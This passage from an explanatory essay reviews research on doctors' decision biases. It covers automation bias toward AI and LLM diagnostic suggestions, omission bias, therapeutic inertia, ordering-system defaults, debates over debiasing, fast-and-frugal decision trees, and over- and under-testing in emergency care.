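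Shurtz's explanation is plausible, although the two kinds of visit differed in other ways and the evidence for a difference between them is not strong. A doctor who has known a woman for ten years already knows most of what the script calls for, so her age would add less than it would for a doctor meeting her for the first time, who sees her age at the top of the record and not much else.

### An AI's answer as the cue

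An AI's suggested diagnosis is like the nurse's "CHF", except that it often comes with an argument. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation.

That review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were simulated, and were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

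LLMs can also give reasons for their wrong answers. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a case that researchers in Lahore used to test physicians. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI's suggestion, an error the researchers had planted, was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The argument for ALS cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, that was not in the physicians' case notes.

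Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations were wrong in three of the six cases. Physician graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

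The group with accurate advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases must have been larger than the gap between the averages. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones. They would still have been right most of the time, but wrong about four times as often as the group with accurate advice.

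The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. A physician who ignored all the wrong advice might still have scored below the comparison group, because correct advice was helping that group. Every physician also took the course, so the trial cannot show whether training protects against wrong advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically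 biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they saw the biased model's predictions. Adding explanations to the biased predictions recovered little of the loss. A clinician who knows which part of an X-ray a model used still has to judge whether the model interpreted it correctly, which is much the same task as reading the X-ray.

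### When it is reasonable to follow the adviser

Doctors should often follow an adviser who is usually right, and they will then sometimes follow wrong advice. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are:

odds that the AI is right = (AI's usual odds of being right) ÷ (doctor's odds of being right)

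If the AI is right nine times in ten (odds of 9 to 1) and the doctor four times in five (4 to 1), the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25 to 1. The AI is therefore right in about 69% of their disagreements. A doctor who always defers to the AI will be wrong in the other 31%, but deferring is still the better policy if the doctor knows nothing else.

The doctor usually knows something besides the AI's advice. The woman with drooping eyelids had a blood result that pointed strongly to myasthenia gravis. If doctors who see that result are right 99 times in 100, the odds that the AI is right become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A physician who still writes down ALS is over-relying on the advice, whereas following it would have been a reasonable mistake if the findings had been evenly balanced.

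Few experiments separate these two situations, and in most of them the advice is wrong far more often than doctors would expect from a good adviser. Half of the advice to Qazi's second group was wrong. The radiologists had even more reason to trust their adviser, because its first ten suggestions were correct. An adviser that is right only 70% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would get ten in a row right about 3 times in 100. The most experienced radiologists, who could see most for themselves, were swayed least, as the formula implies they should be. But even they did far worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one.

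In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points with the standard model and fell 11.3 points with the biased one. As a rough estimate, these effects would cancel out if the biased model handled about 28% of cases. A tool that fails only for one small group of patients could therefore raise accuracy overall while harming that group.

Doctors may not defer to AI any more than they do to colleagues. In a randomised study reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed the advice came from. They seem to have responded to the advice itself, which is sensible when they can judge its quality. Doing so is riskier if AI models make errors that human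 specialists rarely make, such as citing a test that nobody ordered, because doctors are not used to checking for them.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial from Qazi's university, Lahore University of Management Sciences, gives physicians the AI's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded signal of its confidence in each case, both of which bear on the formula. The confidence signal can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

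A simpler remedy is for doctors to form a view before seeing the AI's, so that the AI is no longer the first cue. Two trials that Bihorac describes offer little support for this. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had 70 physicians work through written cases, and the average score was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be chance. An AI given the physician's list also tends to repeat it. In the other trial, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI that became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. If AI advice misled doctors mainly because it came first, changing the order should have helped more, so the AI's apparent authority may matter more than its timing.

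## Doing too little, doing too much and keeping to the default

A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis still has to decide whether to act on it. In omission bias, a person prefers harm from not acting to equal or smaller harm from acting. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a doctor who is unsure about giving a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with a mild stroke, and gives too much weight to the bleed it might cause and too little to the effects of leaving the stroke untreated. Commission bias is the opposite tendency, to act because action feels safer, as when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a cough that is almost certainly viral.

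Status quo preference is a liking for whatever is already in place. It closely resembles omission bias because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. They lead to different choices when the current state will end unless somebody acts. If a prescription lapses after a month, omission bias favours letting it lapse, while status quo preference favours renewing it. According to *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, the psychologists Ritov and Baron separated the two in three experiments. People showed omission bias whether acting would change the status quo or preserve it, but they had no consistent preference for the status quo when both options required action or neither did.

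Therapeutic inertia means failing to start or step up treatment when the patient's results call for it. The term describes the behaviour whatever its cause, which could be either bias or a good reason.

### Twenty events prevented, five caused

Suppose 60 in every 1,000 patients with some condition will have a stroke over the next few years without treatment. Treating all 1,000 prevents 20 of those strokes but causes 5 serious bleeds, which are on average as bad as a stroke. Treatment therefore reduces the number of serious events from 60 to 45, so a doctor who wants as few as possible should treat.

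Now let *w* be the number of prevented harms that the doctor counts as equal to one harm caused by treatment. The doctor will treat if

20 > 5 × *w*, which means *w* < 4

In this case, a doctor who counts a harm they cause as twice as bad as one they prevent will still treat. A doctor who doesn't treat, and has no other reason to hold back, must be counting the harm they cause as more than four times as bad. With enough answers to cases like this, from doctors or from an AI model, researchers can estimate this weight, *w*.

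Ordinary practice can easily give a doctor a large *w*. A doctor who treats 200 of these patients will, on average, prevent four strokes and cause one bleed. The bleed happens to a particular patient, whose family may ask about the drug, but nobody can tell which four patients would have had strokes without it. Another eight patients have strokes despite the treatment.

Withholding treatment can also be right. If the bleeds are usually fatal and the strokes mostly mild, a bleed may be more than four times as bad as a stroke. The patient may also be at lower risk of stroke than the people in the trial. A drug's benefit is usually smaller for patients at lower risk, while its side effects may stay about as common. The treatment here prevents a third of strokes, so among patients with only 12 strokes per 1,000, it would prevent 4 strokes and still cause 5 bleeds.

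A *w* above 1 may also not be a mistake, since many patients seem to have one. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes patients and parents who refuse a vaccine that carries minimal risk and prevents a common and dangerous illness. If a patient understands the numbers and still minds a harm more when treatment causes it, the doctor has some reason to respect that, as Marcus's doctor respected his dread of waiting. The doctor's own fear of regret is a worse reason for a *w* above 1, because the patient bears the harm. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, an interview study of physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, notes the debate over whether regret should formally count in a decision and recommends at least telling physicians how much it matters.

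Commission bias fits the same formula. If a treatment prevents 5 harms and causes 20 equally bad ones, only a doctor whose *w* is below a quarter will give it. A doctor's *w* can fall that low when other people would blame the doctor for doing nothing. A patient with a missed cancer can point to the scan the doctor did not order, but a patient harmed by an unnecessary scan may never trace the harm to it. The same doctor can therefore do both too little and too much, as the Chinese doctors in Fang and colleagues' study did after malpractice suits.

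### Looking for omission bias in physicians

For *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005), researchers mailed written cases to 500 randomly chosen members of the American College of Chest Physicians, and 125 replied. Each physician received one of two versions of every case, only one of which let them keep things as they were by doing nothing.

In a case of suspected pulmonary embolism, 71% of physicians chose the inferior plan when they had the extra option of doing nothing, compared with 53% without it. In a case of septic shock, the figures were 50% and 29%. In a case about tube feeding, the option made no clear difference (54% and 50%). The embolism result could easily be due to chance, because it only just reached statistical significance and was one of three tests. Three-quarters of the physicians approached did not take part. Because doing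 nothing also meant changing nothing, the results do not separate omission bias from status quo preference.

A later randomised trial, *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions*, found little evidence of omission bias. Some physicians had to decide whether to keep an intensive care bed reserved for a patient having planned surgery or give it to a patient who clearly needed intensive care, and only a small percentage kept the reservation. Others chose between the same kinds of patient with no reservation in place. They often chose wrongly and found the decision harder. Having an existing plan may have helped the first group, perhaps because the plan was so clearly wrong.

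Outside such experiments, direct evidence is scarce. The review of prehospital care found three articles that reported omission bias. In one, a case report, clinicians looking back on their care of a 15-year-old boy thought they had worried more about a bleed from blood thinners than about a clot spreading to his lungs.

### One drug or two

*Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995) reports an experiment on inaction. In it, 287 Ontario family physicians received the case of a patient with osteoarthritis. Half could start one new drug or none, and the other half could start either of two similar drugs or neither. In the first group, 72% prescribed the drug, but only 53% of the second group prescribed either one.

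Something is wrong with these choices, whichever treatment is best. Some doctors who would have chosen the first drug, or no drug, might prefer a second one. But adding a second drug gives a doctor who wanted the first no reason to prescribe nothing. The share prescribing nothing should therefore have stayed at 28% or fallen, but it rose to 47%. About one doctor in five seems to have prescribed nothing only because there was another drug to consider.

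This assumes that the number of options gives the doctor no information. A doctor who sees a single drug may take it for the recommended one, and a doctor who sees two equivalent drugs may infer that neither is special. But these inferences are a poor basis for deciding how to treat the patient's hip.

Redelmeier and Shafir found similar shifts among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons, who had to decide which patients should have surgery on a neck artery first. They also found them among 41 Ontario legislators, who were more likely to close no hospital when they had two candidates for closure instead of one. But Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* reports that the two researchers called such effects "often mild and by no means rampant" in medicine. Redelmeier proposed that doctors name their second choice and check that the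 first is better.

Later studies have not reproduced the result. For the doctoral study *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave 190 physicians the osteoarthritis case and found that they were equally likely to prescribe a drug whether one or two were available. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, found the opposite effect. They gave 402 US physicians an updated version of the hip case and a new case about back pain, in which an alert suggested replacing an opioid with an ordinary anti-inflammatory drug.

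| Share choosing an alternative to the current plan | One alternative offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain: add an anti-inflammatory to a surgical referral | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain: replace the opioid | 30.5% | 56.4% |

Careless answering might explain some of this rise, but not all of it. Somebody who clicks at random will pick an alternative half the time if there is one and two-thirds of the time if there are two, so the second alternative adds at most 17 percentage points, even if everybody clicks at random. In the back pain case, the rise was 25 points for physicians who saw exactly two alternatives, and it was no bigger with three or four. It is also strange that 58% of the one-alternative group were women, compared with 41% of the other group, because that is a large gap for groups of 200 formed by chance.

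Nearly the same hip case has produced a fall, no change and a rise. The most likely explanation is that doctors read a list of options partly as advice. Altinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when the menu grouped these on one line and listed each preferred treatment separately. Doctors may take a list of three anti-inflammatories and one opioid as a sign that most colleagues would choose an anti-inflammatory, whereas two near-identical drugs in a letter from 1995 may have suggested only that the choice was difficult.

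### Nine in ten live, one in ten die

Wording can also change a choice when the options stay the same, an effect psychologists call framing. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions other than lung cancer to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carries a risk of death soon after the operation but offers a better chance of long-term survival.

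All three groups found surgery much more attractive when they were given the probability of living instead of the probability of dying. As the result is usually reported, 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survive the first month, and 50% did when they read that 10% die in it. Surgery was also more popular when the researchers gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to various dates, and when they named the treatments. The effect of naming the treatments may not be a bias, because physicians who know that a treatment is surgery can use knowledge that the figures leave out.

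The physicians in this experiment were choosing for themselves as imaginary patients, which is different from advising someone else, though a doctor who finds one wording more persuasive may well use it with patients. Roswarski's physicians showed no framing effect on a similar case, while psychology students did. His version gave both kinds of figures together to remove the effect, so his result suggests a way to prevent it in doctors more than it contradicts McNeil and colleagues. In another of his cases, the wording swayed physicians when the patients had haemophilia but not when they were intravenous drug users.

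### Written cases and real patients

*Clarifying the muddle*, a 2026 paper on how to classify such errors, notes that researchers have identified more than a hundred cognitive biases in medicine. The evidence for most of them is much weaker than that number suggests. *Cognitive biases and heuristics in medical decision making* (2015) reviewed 213 studies and found that 77% used hypothetical cases and only 34% studied medical staff. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* adds that early papers on medicine were mostly narrative, describing a few biases and explaining how each could mislead a doctor without showing that it did.

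Evidence on framing, the effect of extra options and omission bias comes mainly from written cases, and studies of physicians have given mixed results for each. The best evidence of omission bias in practice is indirect. Choudhry and colleagues found that Ontario doctors reacted more reliably after a patient bled on warfarin than after a patient had a stroke without it. Evidence from ordinary care is much stronger for two other patterns. Doctors often leave treatment unchanged when a patient's results are above target, and they often accept the ordering system's default.

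### Above target, with no change in treatment

SPRINT was a large US trial that assigned people at high risk of heart disease to a systolic blood pressure target of either 120 or 140. Conditions were unusually good for treating high blood pressure. Patients got their drugs free, trained staff measured their pressure with an automated device, and the trial encouraged clinicians to add drugs or raise doses until the patient reached the target. *Analysis of Therapeutic Inertia and Race and Ethnicity* (Zheutlin, Mondesir and colleagues, 2022) examined about 58,000 visits at which blood pressure was above target. Clinicians did not step up treatment at 51% to 60% of these visits, depending on the target and the patient's ethnic group. In community practice, the estimate is more than 80%.

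Those figures overstate the failure. For patients with the 140 target, the protocol called for more treatment only after two high readings in a row or one of at least 160, but the main analysis counted every visit above target. Clinicians were more likely to leave treatment unchanged when the patient was older or already on a lot of treatment, and less likely when the pressure was higher, which looks more like judgment than neglect. A doctor may reasonably decline to add a fourth drug for a 78-year-old whose reading is 123.

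Doubt about the reading is another good reason to wait. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and patients whom a doctor singles out for a high reading will usually have a lower one next time. A simple estimate is:

usual pressure ≈ group average + *r* × (reading − group average)

Here *r* is the share of the variation between single readings that comes from lasting differences between patients. If similar patients average 134 and *r* is 0.5, a reading of 144 suggests a usual pressure of about 139, which is below 140. *The Quandary of Improving Hypertension Control* summarises a study of 1,169 diabetic patients with raised readings, *The role of clinical uncertainty in treatment decisions*, which examined this explanation.

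*Clinical inertia in cardiovascular risk management*, a Spanish study by Abellán Alemán, Sánchez-Rubio Lezcano and colleagues (2026), counted inertia only if a patient who took the prescribed medicines went 90 days without any change in drug treatment. Doctors left treatment unchanged for 49% of patients with uncontrolled blood pressure, 38% with uncontrolled cholesterol and 31% with uncontrolled diabetes. But blood pressure fell about equally whether or not doctors changed treatment. After 90 days it was still too high in 47% of the patients whose treatment had stayed the same and 44% of those whose treatment had changed.

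The study was too small to rule out a benefit of up to 14 percentage points, and the harm from untreated high blood pressure takes years to appear. LDL cholesterol fell twice as far in patients without inertia, though they had started with higher levels. Across all three conditions combined, patients with inertia were more likely to have at least one result still above target (82% against 72%). Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a patient with three raised results has three chances to be counted as having inertia and three chances to stay above target.

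Inaction can also come from patients, who may refuse another drug because they fear side effects or want to try diet and exercise first, as the 44-year-old with new hypertension might have done. Abellán Alemán and colleagues did not record these reasons, so some of the inertia they reported was probably a shared decision.

Lack of time explains some of it too. When Cotton, Aspy and Mold (2006) studied why doctors had not responded to raised blood pressure in diabetic patients, competing demands came up in 10 cases, or 13.7%. The doctors also gave clinical reasons, and the researchers said quality measures should allow for legitimate ones. Hurry may lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics, but here it probably leads them to put off treatment, because a new blood pressure drug needs explaining and a doctor who is running late leaves it for the next visit.

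Fear of liability is harder to measure here. A patient who faints and breaks a hip a week after starting a new drug can blame the doctor who prescribed it, while one who has a stroke six years after a doctor left treatment unchanged probably has nobody to blame. That would push doctors towards inertia, but in SPRINT a serious side effect in the previous month did not make clinicians less likely to step up treatment.

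### What happens if nobody objects

The default in an ordering system is what happens if the doctor does nothing. Changing it changes which choice requires action, but not the medical options. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a change of default at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Palliative care relieves symptoms and supports seriously ill patients, and guidelines recommend it early in advanced cancer. Normally the cancer doctor has to request it. In seven of the clinics, an algorithm identified suitable patients and the doctor received a message saying that a referral would go ahead. Doctors who objected had 48 hours to reply with a reason. If the doctor did not object, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit.

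Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of the 296 patients in these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% of the 266 patients in the other eight. Doctors objected for only about one patient in ten, most often because the symptoms did not seem bad enough. So the rate under the usual system can't have been low because doctors had carefully judged that most of these patients should not go. Status quo preference may not be the whole explanation, because the new system also saved doctors the work of raising the subject and making the referral.

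The trial also provides some evidence about doing too much. Among patients who died, 6.5% in the default clinics had received chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% in the others. These percentages represent only 6 and 14 patients, so the difference is uncertain. Patients in the default clinics did not report a better quality of life or live longer.

*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* describes a hospital study that tested a simpler change and gave clearer evidence. The researchers made a platelet count the default order after a blood transfusion, and the share of patients with an order rose from 7% to 59.4%. When they reversed the change, it fell back to 7.5%, so new knowledge or sicker patients are unlikely to explain the rise.

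Defaults have worked less reliably against overuse. Lowering the preset number of opioid tablets has reduced excessive prescribing in some trials and increased it in one. A preset of ten tablets may lead a doctor who would have prescribed thirty to prescribe fewer, but it can also lead one who would have prescribed five to prescribe more.

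## Whether shortcuts, or missing knowledge, cause the errors

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about why doctors choose badly. Some blame biased shortcuts and others blame gaps in knowledge, while a group of psychologists around Gerd Gigerenzer thinks a good shortcut is often the best way to decide. Anyone who wants to train doctors to choose better needs to know the cause, although a hospital can change the default in its ordering system without knowing it. Most of the argument concerns diagnosis, where mistakes are common. Up to one in five emergency diagnoses may be wrong, according to Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*.

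### The case against shortcuts

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry is the best-known advocate of the view that errors come largely from bias. His *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) attributes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to cognitive errors and calls these highly preventable. Its remedy is metacognition, or watching one's own thinking. A doctor who knows where people usually go wrong can adopt a rule that forces a check, such as always looking for a second fracture after finding the first. In *Cognitive debiasing 1*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) note that several such methods have the doctor deliberately break away from Type 1 thinking and check the intuitive answer with Type 2 thinking. They also think tired or overloaded doctors are more prone to bias.

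Much of the support for the view that shortcuts cause the errors comes from reviews of past mistakes. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals. The investigators attributed only about 3% of the errors to missing knowledge and the vast majority to flawed reasoning. In one case, a doctor diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a high white cell count, although the patient had a bone marrow disorder and the count had been stable. The investigators thought the doctor had given the count too much weight. But a doctor who didn't know that the count can stay high in such patients would have made the same mistake, and the record might look the same either way.

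Estimates also depend on who makes them. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* cites an estimate that cognitive factors contribute to up to 75% of errors in internal medicine. When doctors reflected on their own mistakes, they blamed their thinking for up to 42% of them in internal medicine and up to 30% in emergency medicine.

### Labels applied afterwards

*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) defends teaching doctors about bias. It responds to the psychologist Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues, who had argued, with some caution, that missing knowledge is the main cause of diagnostic errors. Norman's group accepted that bias and missing knowledge both contribute, and thought the existing studies too weak to show how the two interact. But they found no good evidence that most errors come from bias, or that teaching doctors to recognise biases prevents errors. The group included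 Mamede, who had written about debiasing with Croskerry.

One of their objections is that people find biases in a case once they know it went wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* with 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who should know the common biases better than most. Each physician read eight ambiguous cases and chose from a list the biases they saw in the doctor's reasoning. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

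The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The values for individual biases were between 0.000 and 0.044.

This weakens the investigation of 100 errors, because the investigators knew that every diagnosis had been wrong. It doesn't show that the doctors in those cases reasoned without bias. *Teaching Critical Thinking* points out that clinical reasoning is fast, and that doctors rarely write it down and may not be aware of it. A bias could easily leave no trace in a written case, but so could a gap in knowledge. The natural experiments on complications and birthdays avoid this problem, because nobody has to guess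 what a particular doctor was thinking.

### What helps when researchers test it

If errors come from Type 1 thinking that Type 2 thinking fails to correct, doctors who take longer should be more accurate. In 2012 Sherbino and colleagues found instead that correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones. That is weak evidence against the theory, because people solve easy cases both quickly and correctly. Experiments that change the instructions are more useful. In three of them, researchers told some participants to be careful and thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and found no difference in accuracy. In another experiment, severe time pressure did make novices less accurate.

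Courses on bias have mostly disappointed as well. Two courses for medical students on emergency rotations did not reduce errors on written cases. After a workshop for family medicine residents, supervisors rated the residents no better at recognising biases or making diagnoses. In a trial of two checklists, one asked general questions, such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, and had no significant benefit. The other listed 25 diagnoses that could explain the case, and doctors who used it were more accurate. Reminding doctors of possible diagnoses apparently helped more than warning them about flaws in their thinking.

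There is also some evidence that shortcuts cause errors. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study in which Chew and colleagues gave final-year students five cases with common biases built in. Students who had learned about biases did significantly better. However, the cases contained the kinds of bias those students had just studied, and it is unclear whether they would notice one that arose naturally on a busy ward. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that debiasing alone has had inconsistent benefits.

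The most consistently successful method makes doctors go back over the content of the case. In deliberate reflection, which Mamede, Schmidt and their colleagues developed, the doctor writes down the findings, picks out those that don't fit the working diagnosis, lists other diagnoses and checks each one against the findings. Mamede and colleagues tested it against availability bias in a 2010 experiment in JAMA. Internal medicine residents worked on one set of cases and then diagnosed new ones by first impression, including some that looked like earlier cases but had a different cause. Second-year residents did worse on these look-alikes, often because they gave the earlier diagnosis. When the residents went through the look-alikes again using reflection, their accuracy improved.

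Croskerry could explain the result as Type 2 thinking correcting a Type 1 error, but Norman's group thinks reflection works by making doctors retrieve and reorganise what they know. Another study supports Norman's explanation. Careful analysis helped residents with complex cases but not simple ones, which they could already solve. It helped students with simple cases but not complex ones, presumably because they didn't yet know enough to solve those however long they thought.

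Reflection also requires doctors to notice that they need it. Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which of their quick diagnoses to review. The residents tended to choose cases they had got wrong, but they changed only 8% of their wrong diagnoses, so their overall accuracy barely rose.

### Three questions about chest pain

Gigerenzer's group rejects an assumption both camps share, that knowledge or effort has to make up for shortcuts. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer argue in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* that heuristics are neither good nor bad in themselves and work well in situations that suit them. Their main example comes from a small rural hospital in Michigan, where residents chose whether to send patients with suspected acute heart disease to the coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. Green and Mehr (1997) report in *What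 alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* that in 1984 and 1985 the residents sent 90% of these patients to the unit, although only 22% turned out to have had a heart attack.

In 1987 Green presented these figures at a department conference, along with a formula called the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. It combines seven findings from the patient's history and electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) into a probability of acute heart disease. Green and Mehr then ran a year-long trial in which, every other week, residents had cards showing the probabilities. The cards did not seem to help, since 57% of patients went to the unit in weeks with cards and 53% in weeks without.

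But the share had already fallen to 56% in the six months before the trial, and by then the residents were about as accurate as the formula. During the trial year, 13 of the 15 patients who had heart attacks went to the unit when they were admitted, but so did a little under half of the patients without heart attacks.

Months later, the residents could not recall the probabilities but could name the findings. Green and Mehr suspected that doctors had been paying attention to details that predict little, and that the talk had taught them where to look. To show that nobody needed to do the calculation, they wrote a simple rule. Wegwarth and colleagues draw it as a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question ends the search:

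1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment, a part of the trace that often shifts when the heart muscle lacks blood? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the patient's main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed with a monitor.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one other finding from the formula, such as an earlier heart attack or the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain? If so, send the patient to the unit. If not, use an ordinary bed.

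Suppose a 61-year-old man has had pressure in his chest for an hour. His ECG is normal, so the doctor moves on to the second question, whether chest pain is his main complaint. It is, so the doctor asks the third. The patient has used nitroglycerin for earlier bouts of pain, so he goes to the coronary care unit. According to the card, his chance of acute heart disease is 27%. If he had never used nitroglycerin, the chance would be 19%, and under the tree he would go to an ordinary bed. The doctor doesn't need to know his blood pressure or whether he smokes to use the tree.

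The tree can also miss people. A woman with diabetes who comes in exhausted and nauseous, with no ST change and no chest pain, would be assigned an ordinary bed after two questions. The formula would work poorly for her too, and the card included a warning that people with diabetes may have few or none of the listed signs.

Wegwarth and colleagues explain why a rule that uses less information can predict as well as one that uses more. A model with many adjustable weights will partly fit chance patterns in the records of the patients used to build it. Those patterns won't recur in new patients, so the model predicts new cases less well than it fits the old ones. This is called overfitting, and a short rule is less prone to it. Their second example is a rule for children with pneumonia, which tells doctors to prescribe a macrolide antibiotic only if the child is over three and has had a fever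 for more than two days. The rule correctly identified 72% of the cases at high risk of the bacterium for which macrolides are the first choice, compared with 75% for a scoring system that doctors have to look up in a table.

The coronary care example is weaker than it first appears. Wegwarth and colleagues say the tree was more accurate than the formula, while Green and Mehr claimed only that it did as well. Green and Mehr also seem to have scored the tree on their own 292 patients, 59 of whom had heart attacks. By Wegwarth and colleagues' own distinction, that would test fit rather than prediction. In an editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, Hagen (1997) doubted that one talk had changed the residents, because they had also received months of informal feedback.

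Evidence that such trees help patients is also limited. *Evaluation of a fast-and-frugal clinical decision algorithm (‘pathways’) on clinical outcomes* examined a tree for choosing blood thinners for hospital patients with COVID-19. Patients treated according to the tree and those treated without it did not differ overall in deaths, clots or major bleeding.

The Michigan result also supports the view of Norman's group. If Green and Mehr are right, the residents kept using a shortcut but applied it to better information, because they had learned which findings mattered.

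### Too many tests and too few

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a working paper later published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, judged doctors' decisions against what happened to their patients. They examined which patients doctors tested for a new blockage in the heart's arteries during 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked US hospital. Doctors can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries and injects dye that shows blockages on X-ray.

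Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a machine learning model to predict which tests would lead to treatment for a blockage, using only information available when the patient arrived. They then applied it to visits not used in training. This avoids the hindsight problem that Zwaan and colleagues found, because each patient's estimated risk does not depend on how that visit turned out.

Over-testing is fairly easy to detect because tested patients have results. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% needed treatment for a blockage, compared with 55% of the highest tenth. Testing cost about $90,000 on average for each year of life gained, which is below the common limit of $150,000 for good value, but 62% of the tests exceeded that limit.

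Under-testing is harder to detect, because nobody knows what a test would have found in an untested patient. Judging doctors by the model's predictions alone would be unfair, because doctors have information the model lacks, such as how ill a patient looks. Taken at face value, the predictions implied 2,738 blockages among high-risk untested patients, whereas doctors had found 266 among all the tested patients in the same sample. Where ECGs were available, adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients. Some of the doctors' apparent mistakes were therefore good decisions based on information missing from the model.

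Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted the deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late-diagnosed heart attacks among untested patients in the next 30 days. They compared the rate with 2%, the level at which widely used clinical rules call for considering a test. Among all eligible untested patients, the rate was 1.1%, so doctors were right not to test most of them. In the two highest-risk groups, which made up about 0.9% of untested patients, the rate was 8.3%.

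Doctors who recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing medicines. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that 4.3% of high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG had one of these events within 30 days.

They also used a natural experiment. Some emergency department shifts tested more patients than others, and a patient's arrival time largely determined which shift they met. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points (about a third) less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Among patients in general, more testing had no detectable effect on health. The shifts that tested more may also have provided better care in other ways, but that should have helped lower-risk patients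 too. Less detailed Medicare claims from across the United States also showed both over-testing and under-testing.

The combination of errors is informative because of a simple rule. A doctor tests if

estimated risk of a blockage > threshold for testing

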